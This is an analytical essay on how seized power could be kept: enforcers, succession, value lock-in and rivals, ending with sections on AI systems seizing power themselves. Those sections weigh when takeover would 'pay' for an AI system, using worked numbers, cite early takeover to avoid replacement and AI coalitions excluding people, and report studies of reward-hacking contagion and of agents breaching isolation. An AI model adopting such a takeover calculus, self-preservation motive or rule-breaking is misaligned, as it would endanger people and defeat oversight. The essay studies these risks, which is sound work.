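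The ruler would still depend on far fewer people. A few thousand engineers are easier to pay and watch than an army of several hundred thousand. But engineers are harder to replace than conscripts, and many already know one another, so they might organise a refusal more easily. Their bargaining power would last only until AI could do their work. Forethought expects AI to take over AI research, after which a ruler might need no engineers at all.

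In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) study how civilian authorities could lose control of the computers that run military AI. They note that AI increases what a state can do while making the person in charge dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. They think controlling the computers wouldn't be enough for a coup, because officials and commanders must still decide whether to comply. They present this as a limit on their technical analysis and don't claim to have tested it. It is a good description of governments that people still run, but it wouldn't apply to a ruler who had replaced his officials and commanders with AI.

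### Whether AI enforcers would stay loyal

The legal theorist Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people by threatening them, but nobody can imprison an AI system or frighten it into confessing. They also depend on loyalty to the nation or the party, which an AI system can only simulate. Hackers and hostile AI agents can attack these states from across a border. And if AI reduces the need for human labour, these states will have more redundant and disaffected citizens, whom they can no longer manage in the old ways.

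Veitch gives no data, and some of these reasons are weaker than others. A ruler doesn't need to threaten a machine he can retrain or switch off, and a weapon can be reliable without being loyal. An AI's lack of fear and loyalty becomes a problem only if it acts on its own goals, perhaps even seizing power for itself. Citizens made redundant by AI would have many grievances, but they couldn't strike, and a ruler with automated police might not care how they felt.

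The point about hackers is stronger. Forethought warns that if AI from a single developer designed most of an army's systems, many of them might share the same flaws, so an intruder could seize or disable a large number at once. Arendt observed that weapons change hands when soldiers stop obeying, but a machine army's weapons could change hands without anyone's loyalties changing.

Shared flaws matter even without an intruder, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 armed units, each with a 1 percent chance of disobeying him in a crisis (these numbers are invented). On average ten units will disobey however he builds his army, but the chance of a disaster depends on whether they fail separately or together.

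| How the 1,000 units fail | Average number that disobey | Chance that at least half disobey | Chance that all disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit fails independently | 10 | practically none | practically none |
| All run one model and fail together | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Half run one model and half another | 10 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Ten models run 100 units each | 10 | practically none | practically none |

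If a crisis of this kind came every year, an army that ran on one model would desert its ruler completely about once a century, which is close to the 1.1 percent yearly rate at which revolutionary regimes have broken down. With two models, the ruler would rarely lose the whole army, but he would be twice as likely to lose half of it and face a civil war as he would be to lose all of it with one model. Rulers who set up rival human forces run much the same risk.

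Ten models would solve most of the problem if they failed independently, but independence is hard to achieve. Sahoo and Shenk cite research showing that related models make the same errors. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write many versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

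Human soldiers don't fail independently either, since each watches what the others do, and something similar can happen among AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong and could be passed only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

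Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection, because many agents copied cheats even when the record showed they had been rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings.

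These experiments bear on the loyalty of AI soldiers only by analogy. The agents were trying to pass tests on programming problems, not deciding whether to obey a ruler. The cheating also didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so contagion isn't inevitable. Still, the results are a warning that an AI system can behave well when tested alone and badly among thousands of others.

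This kind of contagion could hurt the ruler by spreading disobedience through his army, or help him by spreading a willingness to break the rules that protect his subjects. If one unit fired on a crowd and the shared record showed that its commanders had approved, other units might take this as permission, much as Vaid's agents did when a cheat was accepted. A safeguard that held in every individual test could therefore still fail in use.

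### How close rulers are to doing without people

To stop depending on people completely, a ruler would need machines that obeyed him reliably, enough of them to do the physical work, and a supply of chips and electricity that nobody could cut off. None of these conditions held in late 2026.

AI agents still do things nobody asked them to do. Sahoo and Shenk cite a 2026 incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through shared infrastructure and pooled their discoveries. They also cite reports of agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. A ruler might tolerate such lapses in a tax office but could hardly accept them in the force that guarded him.

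Weapons that attack without a human decision about each target have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target that an operator has chosen and fly the last stretch by themselves, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that drone warfare there was not yet fully autonomous. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

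Armed drones already exist in large numbers, and Ukraine alone made about two million drones of all kinds in 2024. They are much better suited to killing people than to governing them, because they can't search a flat, guard a prison or check papers at a roadblock. Ground robots have begun to do a little of this work. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, though human operators were steering the machines.

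General-purpose robots are far scarcer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The American occupation of Japan began with 450,000 troops, even though the Japanese government and police largely cooperated. At ten times the 2025 rate, manufacturers would still need more than three years to ship that many robots, and today's robots can't do most of what a soldier does.

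Cost may be less of an obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. Running 450,000 robots around the clock would cost about 71 billion dollars a year at 18 dollars an hour, roughly Britain's defence budget, and about 4 billion at one dollar an hour.

Chips are the part of the supply that a ruler would find hardest to produce himself. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. The United States itself depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

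An embargo would work slowly, however, because the ruler would keep the chips he already had. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 chips, during which faulty processors or memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. At that rate, a ruler who could buy no new chips would still have half of his old ones after seven years. He would probably have more, since technicians can fix many such faults. But his machines would fall steadily further behind those of countries that could still buy new chips.

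The usurper's opponents could cut off electricity much faster. The largest AI data centres use about a gigawatt, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes, and backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. Drones with their own chips could keep flying after a blackout, but they would lose the central system that coordinated them and would soon need charging. Repairing a transformer is also harder for a robot than following and shooting a person, so for some years a usurper might be able to crush an uprising without soldiers but still be vulnerable to a strike by power station workers.

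## Succession, changing goals and foreign rivals

A usurper who survived those years, and eventually replaced even his power station workers, would still grow old and need a successor, who might have different goals. Foreign governments would also keep competing with his. Over decades, these pressures can end a regime even if its subjects and soldiers still obey.

### Why an heir is dangerous

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the main difficulty of succession, which he called the crown-prince problem. A named heir becomes powerful because people expect him to rule. As Sharman explains, the heir also gains if the ruler leaves early, because he has less time to lose his place and longer to rule. A ruler can avoid this problem by naming nobody, but then his supporters can't tell who will reward them once he is dead. They begin to prepare for a fight, and one of them may start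 it while the ruler is still alive.

China may offer a current example. On 24 November 2026 state media announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, for suspected breaches of party discipline and the law. Some observers had thought he might succeed Xi Jinping. In *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, Yang (2026) suggests that Chen's fall illustrates the ruler's dilemma. However, Yang is an exiled critic of the party, and Xi's government has also investigated many officials whom nobody expected to succeed Xi.

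The best evidence on succession comes from monarchies. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how a European monarch's death could set off civil and international wars. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested whether the rule of inheritance made a difference, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some states the eldest son inherited, a rule called primogeniture. In others the elite elected a king, usually from the royal family, or the crown went to the late king's next brother.

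| Who inherited | Monarchs | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Share whom domestic rivals removed | Removals per year of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 21.6 years | 22 years | 16% | 0.7% |
| Elected king | 386 | 12.4 years | 15 years | 49% | 4.0% |
| Next brother | 124 | 9.1 years | 10 years | 57% | 6.3% |

The economist Gordon Tullock had predicted this advantage for eldest sons. A son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die, and the elite know whom to support. A brother of fifty who waits may die before the king does. Elected kings had no fixed heir but still did better than kings whose brother was next in line, so an impatient heir seems more dangerous than an uncertain succession.

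Kokkonen and Sundell found that a king's risk of removal was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, even when they compared different periods within the same states and allowed for parliaments, religion and foreign threats. They did this to check whether only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. They also found that kings whose brothers succeeded them were at least four times as likely to lose the throne as kings whose sons succeeded them. That result is weaker evidence, because a usurper seldom crowns his victim's son. A later book, which Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises, found that primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars when a monarch died.

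A modern usurper can't easily found a dynasty, but he can name a deputy. Sharman finds that autocrats with a vice president face a lower risk of coups, although the crown-prince problem would suggest a higher one. Anne Meng's *Winning the Game of Thrones* uses data on African autocracies to argue that constitutional rules work best when they make the vice president the successor, because he has enough resources to deter other factions. But secure rulers may be more willing to have a vice president, which could also explain the lower coup risk.

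North Korea has passed power from father to son twice. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that each ruler helped build a following for his heir among people outside his own inner circle. The heir governed through these people while pushing aside his father's associates, and later turned on some of his own. Two years after Kim Jong Un took over, his regime executed his uncle Jang Song Thaek, who had been one of the country's most powerful men.

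### What happens when a dictator dies

A dictator's death seldom brings down his regime, though observers often expect it to. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studied the 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent, compared with 43 and 32 percent when leaders left office in other ways. Coups took place in only 6 percent of the years in which a leader died.

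The comparison makes death in office look less dangerous to a regime than it is. The other exits include revolts and coups, which often aim to destroy the regime, and a ruler has to be fairly secure to die naturally in office. Rulers who did so had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Still, when a ruler died, members of the elite evidently had more to gain from agreeing on a new leader than from fighting one another.

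Small risks add up over many successions. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 6 percent of dictatorships with a strong party or similar institution collapsed when the leader died, compared with 22 percent of highly personal ones. If a regime changed leaders every twenty years at these rates of collapse, it would have a 73 percent chance of surviving a century of successions with such an institution, and a 29 percent chance as a personal dictatorship. Over a thousand years, the chances would fall to about 5 percent and one in 250,000. Some of the dictatorships that collapsed would have done so anyway, so the risk from succession itself is probably lower. But a small group that seized a country with AI would start without a ruling party or a royal family, which would put its risk toward the higher end of this range.

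### Leaders who stop believing

An orderly succession can also give power to someone with different aims. After three elderly Soviet leaders died in less than three years, the party's leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, then 54, in March 1985. He had risen through the party in the usual way and wanted to rescue socialism, but he no longer believed in much of what the party had done to protect it. He let newspapers criticise the government, held contested elections and declined to send troops to save the Communist governments of Eastern Europe. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

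The economist Bryan Caplan, who has written about how totalitarian regimes end, thinks this change of leadership explains the collapse. He argued on Econlib (2010) that half-hearted Communists had taken over, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. North Korea gives this some support, since its regime has survived even though the country is poorer than the Soviet Union was. So does China, where the party sent in the army in 1989 and still rules. But terror would not have fixed the causes of the Soviet economy's long stagnation, and Soviet leaders were by then struggling to get soldiers to fire on crowds.

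A regime's goals can change without the regime losing power. After Mao died, his successors broke up the collective farms and let private business return, while the party kept its monopoly on government. A founder who cared about Mao's economic programme would have seen this as a defeat, unlike one who cared only about the party's power. For people living under a usurper, such a change in goals may be the best realistic hope, because his successors could become less cruel without anyone having to overthrow them.

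### Pressure from abroad

Foreign armies ended some of the worst regimes of the twentieth century. Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Foreign intervention accounts for only 5 percent of the dictators' falls that Svolik counted, but aggressive regimes give other countries more reason to intervene.

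War also eliminated badly organised states. Kokkonen and Sundell found that none of the 11 European states that always used election or inheritance by brothers survived to the end of the period, and invaders conquered nine of them. Of the 19 that always used primogeniture, ten survived and invaders conquered only one, Mallorca. Several of the nine lay in the path of the Ottoman Empire, so geography explains part of the difference. Primogeniture seems to have made foreign conquest more likely at first, perhaps because it put inexperienced or inept kings on the throne. It became an advantage only after two or three centuries.

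Competition can also weaken a regime without a war. In what Caplan calls the "totalitarian dilemma" (Econlib, 2005), a regime has to learn from freer countries to keep up with them, but this exposes its future leaders to ideas that may destroy their faith in the regime. If it shuts those ideas out, it falls behind. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a reader asks Caplan why later rulers so often lost their resolve, and points to their glimpses of Western prosperity as a possible reason.

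It is less clear that such glances turn ordinary people against a regime. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could receive West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with Communist rule than those who couldn't, probably because the broadcasts entertained them. Caplan's argument is about future leaders, who had more power to act on what they saw.

### Storing a ruler's goals

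Clare argues that AI could remove each of these limits. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer them or frighten them into submission. Its ruler could also order an AI system to keep pursuing his aims after his death. The system would not age, and its goals would not have to change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the fullest version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-In*. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years. The goals would not have to be a tyrant's, and the paper's examples include keeping future decisions democratic, banning certain weapons, revering a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted.

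The storage itself looks feasible, because computers can keep several copies of a file and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies, and each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a chance *p* of going wrong between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least five copies of the same bit fail at once:

chance that the majority is wrong ≈ 126 × *p*⁵

If *p* is one in a million, this is about one in 10²⁸. A regime could store an AI model of ten trillion bits, check it every day for a million years, and have about one chance in two million of even one wrong bit at the end. The numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the copies fail independently and something keeps replacing worn-out hardware. The calculation also excludes deliberate changes, since an engineer who wanted to alter the goals would alter all nine copies.

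### Old goals and new cases

Copying a goal exactly doesn't settle what it requires in a situation its author never imagined. The American constitution has guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that this clause allowed states to segregate railway carriages, and in 1954 that the same clause, with its wording unchanged, barred them from segregating schools.

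To address this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the written goal along with a mind that can interpret it. The regime might preserve an AI system, or a detailed computer simulation of the ruler's own brain, and ask it to judge each new case. This improves on a written text alone, but a mind stored today would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a dispute over a technology from five centuries later, and learning might change its values. In current AI models, the same billions of numbers determine both what a model knows and how it behaves, so training that adds knowledge can also alter behaviour.

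The regime could avoid this by starting a fresh copy for every case, but then someone would have to brief it. Whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict, much as the chancellor Zhao Gao controlled what his emperor read. Other copies could check the briefing, but they would know just as little about the new world.

A regime could survive all of this without staying faithful to its founder, because its enforcers would only have to accept the same verdict, even one he would have hated. So the argument for stored goals gives more reason to expect durable rule than to expect that a dead ruler will get what he wanted.

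AI might not end disputes over succession either. If the machines obeyed whoever held the highest office, rivals would have more reason to fight for it, because the winner would no longer need to share power with anyone. Longer life could make the crown-prince problem worse. Kings were safe from their sons because the sons could expect to inherit, but the heir of a ruler who might live for three centuries has little reason to wait. Rulers' attempts to extend their lives have so far failed. Clare mentions that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on the effort, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

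A ruler who permanently put an AI system in charge instead of a human heir would avoid these fights. But he would have to trust that its training had worked, because nobody could correct it once he was dead.

### Rivals would have AI too

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that a regime could prevent drift by saving a perfectly loyal AI model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. But a workforce that never changed would fall behind those of countries that kept improving their models. The regime would then face a new form of Caplan's dilemma, in which it must choose between retraining its models and losing ground to its rivals.

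The regime could escape this choice if it got so far ahead that rivals no longer mattered. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could make this possible by speeding up growth itself. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth keeps accelerating, a small head start turns into a huge lead, even if the follower takes exactly the same path. In their example an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*². A country one period ahead is then larger than its rival by a factor of

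*e*^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t* + 1)

| Periods elapsed | Leader's size relative to its rival, steady growth | Leader's size relative to its rival, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1,097 times |

But the follower stays only one period behind. Once the leader runs short of land, energy or ideas and its growth slows, the follower can catch up. To stay ahead permanently, the leader has to use its temporary advantage to take something its rivals can't get back. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest scarce minerals, the best sites for power generation, or resources in space. They compare this to Russia, which had better weapons than many of its neighbours and increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia has kept much of that land through several changes of regime.

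Space is the clearest current case. In a 2026 Forethought newsletter, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could lock its rivals out of orbit. They consider the possibility that SpaceX's Starship rocket will give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and that interceptors in orbit could protect the lead. Rivals could still fight back, for example by jamming.

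Britain's history gives some reason to doubt that a technological lead lasts. Britain industrialised first, and at its peak its empire ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people. But other countries copied or bought its machines, and the American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. Clare notes that states could likewise buy, copy or steal AI invented by others. Copying a model is easier than copying a steel industry, although running the model still takes chips that few countries can make.

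Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but its bombs still make an invasion very dangerous. A country that led in output would need near-perfect missile defences before it could use that lead to control nuclear powers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a country that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could. That would make the period before any country had a lasting lead especially dangerous for everyone, including the country in front.

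The growth argument is therefore a good reason to take a lasting lead seriously, but the leader would still have to complete several hard steps. The argument also doesn't favour tyrants in particular. MacAskill and Moorhouse think authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can force more saving and ignore environmental rules, but a democracy that already had the best AI could be too far ahead for this to matter.

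### A world without rivals

If one regime did defeat or absorb all its rivals, it would no longer have to govern well to survive. No neighbour could exploit a ruler's mistakes, and officials would see no freer country where people lived better. The regime could also use outdated machines indefinitely, which would make a frozen AI workforce much more practical.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came fairly close to this. They took power in 1603 after a civil war, and from the 1630s they kept out nearly all foreigners and forbade Japanese people to leave. Their rule lasted more than 250 years, through famines and many undistinguished rulers, while Japan fell far behind the West in weapons. The regime fell only fifteen years after an American squadron arrived in 1853 and demanded access to Japanese ports, a kind of foreign pressure that a world state would never face.

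Isolation would also remove the outside threats that help hold a regime together. A shared enemy kept the leaders of revolutionary regimes united, and McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that generals are more tempted by a coup when there is no outside threat. These dangers would be serious for a world state with human soldiers but would hardly matter to one whose enforcers were reliable machines. Even without an enemy, a regime could fall if it were too badly run to handle a pandemic or maintain its power stations.

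### Putting numbers on permanent tyranny

On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Clare's article quotes him as saying that this estimate would drop to 0.1 percent if the number of countries never fell, and rise to 25 percent if only one country remained. He admits that this involves guesswork, and he was writing before modern AI, but he clearly considers rival states the most important protection.

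Clare estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. He puts the chance that technology makes permanent rule possible at 25 percent, the chance that someone tries to use it that way at 25 percent, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 5 percent:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 330. Clare says he is very unsure of all three numbers. The second seems too low, given how many rulers have already tried to stay in power for life. If it were 90 percent, the total would be about 1.1 percent. The third covers only rulers who gain a decisive advantage over their rivals, so the estimate leaves out a tyranny that became permanent inside one large country, which Clare elsewhere treats as a serious possibility.

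Caplan also warns that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could enable totalitarianism. Clare accepts the danger but thinks countries may need strong international institutions to manage AI, partly to stop dictators from misusing it. An institution powerful enough to stop any country from building dangerous AI would also be very useful to anyone seeking to rule the world.

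## When AI systems themselves seize power

Political scientists have only counted regimes with human rulers, so their counts don't give a breakdown rate for AI systems that seize power for their own goals. But AI systems would depend on some of the same things as human rulers, and each of these can be examined separately.

### What AI rulers could do without

AI systems would have little need for legitimacy. Weber allowed that rulers could do without it if their staff shared their interests and their subjects were helpless. Copies of an AI model with the same goal would share interests more closely than any human staff, and they could work together without believing that any of them had a right to command the others. They would also have less reason than frightened officials to send one another false reports. People who accepted AI rule would be easier to govern than people who hated it,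 but that affects only how much effort ruling takes.

AI systems don't die of old age, so no heir would be waiting to replace them. But they would face a related succession problem whenever they wanted to build a better model. Human developers can't yet reliably give a new model the goals they intend, and an AI system training its own successor might do no better. It could avoid the risk by never building a successor, but then it would fall behind any rival that did.

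Opposition might be a bigger problem for AI systems than for a human usurper. A general who seizes power can often recruit enforcers from a party, region or sect that expects to gain from his rule, as the Assads did from the Alawites. AI systems would start without such a group. They could still pay human helpers or rule through a human front man, and many people might obey without knowing who was giving the orders.

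### How long AI would need human workers

The most obvious dependence is physical, because people run the power stations, chip factories and mines that AI systems need. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient once it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. Such a population would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centres to hold them. Cotra thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

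Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave a median of 50 years until AI no longer needs humans. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 percent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could soon make them useful. Lee thinks the hardware is far from good enough, especially the hands, and that it breaks too often. He points to a company whose delivery robots worked well on a university campus six years ago. These robots are little more than boxes on wheels, but they still aren't common.

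The number of robots working at any one time depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If shipments of humanoid robots doubled every year from about 13,000 in 2025, they would reach about 13 million in 2035. But if each robot wore out after a week, only about 250,000 would be working at any one time.

Growth could be very fast once robots could do everything people do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Getting to that point quickly would be harder. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but making millions of robots would take years even after someone had designed a perfect one. AI systems could therefore be far better than people at planning a takeover while still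 needing people to keep the power on.

Lee adds that much of the knowledge in a chip factory exists only in the heads of its workers. He thinks that if they all vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects smarter systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also mentions a route that needs few robots, in which AI systems direct laboratory work until they have tiny self-replicating machines. Nobody has shown that this would work, but it is hard to rule out, and if it did work, Lee's evidence about robots would be largely irrelevant.

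In the meantime, AI systems might govern people who did the physical work on their instructions. Cotra suggested workers with earpieces and head-mounted cameras, and asked whether a few thousand would be enough. Lee thought it would take something like tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered across the world, from a mine in Chile to the top of a telephone pole. He thought such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

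The history of military occupation suggests that many people would work for AI systems that had seized power. Germany extracted a large share of French output from workers who needed wages and ration cards. Most people also need electricity, so they would have reason to keep producing it even if data centres used it too. Cotra thinks AI systems might keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. The AI systems would then have good reason to keep those people healthy and at work. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that workers under AI direction could produce about ten times as much physical output as today, through better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. People would therefore have some bargaining power for some years, but to use it, enough of them would have to stop work at once, which has long been difficult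 to organise.

### Barnett's case against violent takeover

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued in a series of forum posts that violent takeover would usually be a bad choice even for an AI system that cared nothing about people. War destroys resources that the winner could have used. If the attempt failed, people would shut the system down. Each ally it recruited could expose the plan. Other AI systems with different goals would have as much to fear from its victory as people would, so Barnett expects any war to have both people and AI systems on each side.

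Barnett suggests that an AI system could get rich instead of seizing power. A system that wanted only to fill the world with paperclips, the standard toy example of a goal people don't share, could sell its labour and spend its wages on paperclips. The more capable it was, the more it would earn. Barnett accepts that people would eventually be easy to defeat, but thinks this would also make defeating them less worthwhile, because they would no longer threaten anyone.

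Barnett compares people in that future to today's pensioners, who own a great deal and could not defend it by force. Younger people leave that property alone, partly because they want the same protection when they are old. AI models become obsolete too, so they might want a rule that protects those who can no longer compete. Barnett tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at about 10 percent. He is much less worried about AI systems lawfully coming to own nearly everything, an outcome many of his critics would also call a catastrophe.

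The comparison with pensioners assumes that AI systems would see people as earlier members of their own society. They might instead enforce property rules that covered only AI systems, as European settlers in North America respected one another's deeds while taking land from Native Americans. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native nations and still ended up with most of their land. Competition is another difficulty. If a developer can always train another system that is just as good, wages will fall towards the cost of running one, and an AI system with only its labour to sell won't get rich.

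Barnett is nevertheless right that how easily an AI system could take over is a poor guide to whether it would want to. An argument that it would take over also depends on what it could get without attempting a takeover.

### When takeover would be rational

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the comparison in more detail in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He begins by describing the kind of AI system that could choose to seize power. Such a system has to make plans, carry them out consistently and understand its situation well enough to consider seizing power. It also has to care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it, which rules out a system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes.

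Such a system would then compare its best plan for seizing power with its best plan that leaves people in charge. Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal 10 million dollars. She would have about an even chance of getting away with it, and would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught. Carlsmith calls the corresponding attitudes in an AI system satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion.

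The employee's 10 million dollars is worth less to her if she has to spend it in hiding. Likewise, power would be worth less to an AI system that had to defend it constantly against revolt. Carlsmith counts an attempt as a success only if the system gets power and keeps it, so his framework can account for unstable rule, but it doesn't treat keeping power as a separate step.

Carlsmith thinks older writing on AI risk could skip most of this analysis because it imagined a single superintelligent system that could take over easily and in many different ways. Such a system could ignore the risk of failure, and if it objected to one method, such as killing people, it could choose another. Even a slight preference for ruling would then be enough to make it act. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if AI improves very quickly, but he thinks people may be able to avoid it because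 slightly weaker AI systems would already be in use and could help guard against the strongest one. A system's other options and its attitude to risk matter much more if its takeover attempt might fail.

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI system could lawfully gain control of 30 percent of the world's resources. If it attempts a takeover instead, it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and the fighting destroys a fifth of everything. It gets nothing if it fails, and nothing if it wins but later loses power. If *k* is its chance of keeping power, then

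value of takeover = 0.8 × 0.8 × *k* = 0.64 × *k*

With a 90 percent chance of keeping power, takeover is worth 0.58, nearly twice the lawful share of 0.30. With a 50 percent chance, it is worth 0.32, barely more than the lawful share. With a 40 percent chance, it is worth 0.26, so the system does better by obeying the law. The break-even chance is 0.30 / 0.64, or about 47 percent.

All these numbers are invented. The table shows how far the break-even point moves when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

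| Assumption | Chance of keeping power above which takeover pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 47% |
| Lawful share is 10% | 16% |
| Lawful share is 50% | 78% |
| People honour the lawful share only half the time | 23% |
| Takeover has a 50% chance of winning | 75% |
| War destroys half of everything | 75% |
| Victory is certain and destroys nothing | 30% |
| The system is cautious (it values resources by their square root) | 77% |

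Like most people, a cautious system would prefer a guaranteed 30 percent to a gamble on getting everything. It is unclear whether AI systems would be this cautious. Someone with a billion dollars has little use for another billion, but a system that wanted paperclips might value the trillionth paperclip as much as the first.

The share an AI system could obtain lawfully greatly affects whether takeover is worthwhile, and estimates of that share vary widely. A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's essay, guessed that AI systems would value their best peaceful option at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. Takeover would then be the better option even if the system expected to lose power almost at once. Barnett could answer that a system doesn't need people to share its values as long as they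 will sell it what it wants. But an AI system can't legally own anything today, so current law gives the reader's low estimate some support.

The example also assumes that the system needs to keep power for as long as power is useful to it, but some goals require power only briefly. A system might want to control rocket factories for a year so that it could send copies of itself into space, where nobody could recall them. Even if it lost power as often as military regimes do, at 13 percent a year, it would have an 87 percent chance of lasting that year, and takeover would be worth 0.56. If it needed ten years, its chance would drop to 25 percent and the value to 0.16. The instability of seized power therefore deters systems that need to hold power for a long time much more than those that can quickly do something irreversible.

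Barnett's critics expect an AI system with unwelcome goals to obey the law while it gathers money and trust, and to seize power only when it no longer needs human workers and has a high chance of keeping power. Waiting is risky for the system because developers often replace their models, and the next one might have different goals. That risk could lead a system to attempt a takeover early, despite poor odds, which would endanger people even if the attempt failed.

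### Bargains among AI systems

Several AI systems might be able to win together even if none could win alone. This is the most serious reply to Barnett, because such systems can make a deal with one another and leave people out, instead of having to choose between fighting everyone and trading with everyone.

Suppose ten equally strong systems could each gain 3 percent of the world's resources lawfully, or could attempt the takeover in the example together and split the proceeds evenly. Each system's lawful share and expected prize are both a tenth of what they were, so the group still needs a 47 percent chance of keeping power for each system to break even. The deal works only if the systems trust one another to share. If one system were weaker and saw a 50 percent chance that its partners would leave it with nothing, it would join only if the group had at least a 94 percent chance of keeping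 power.

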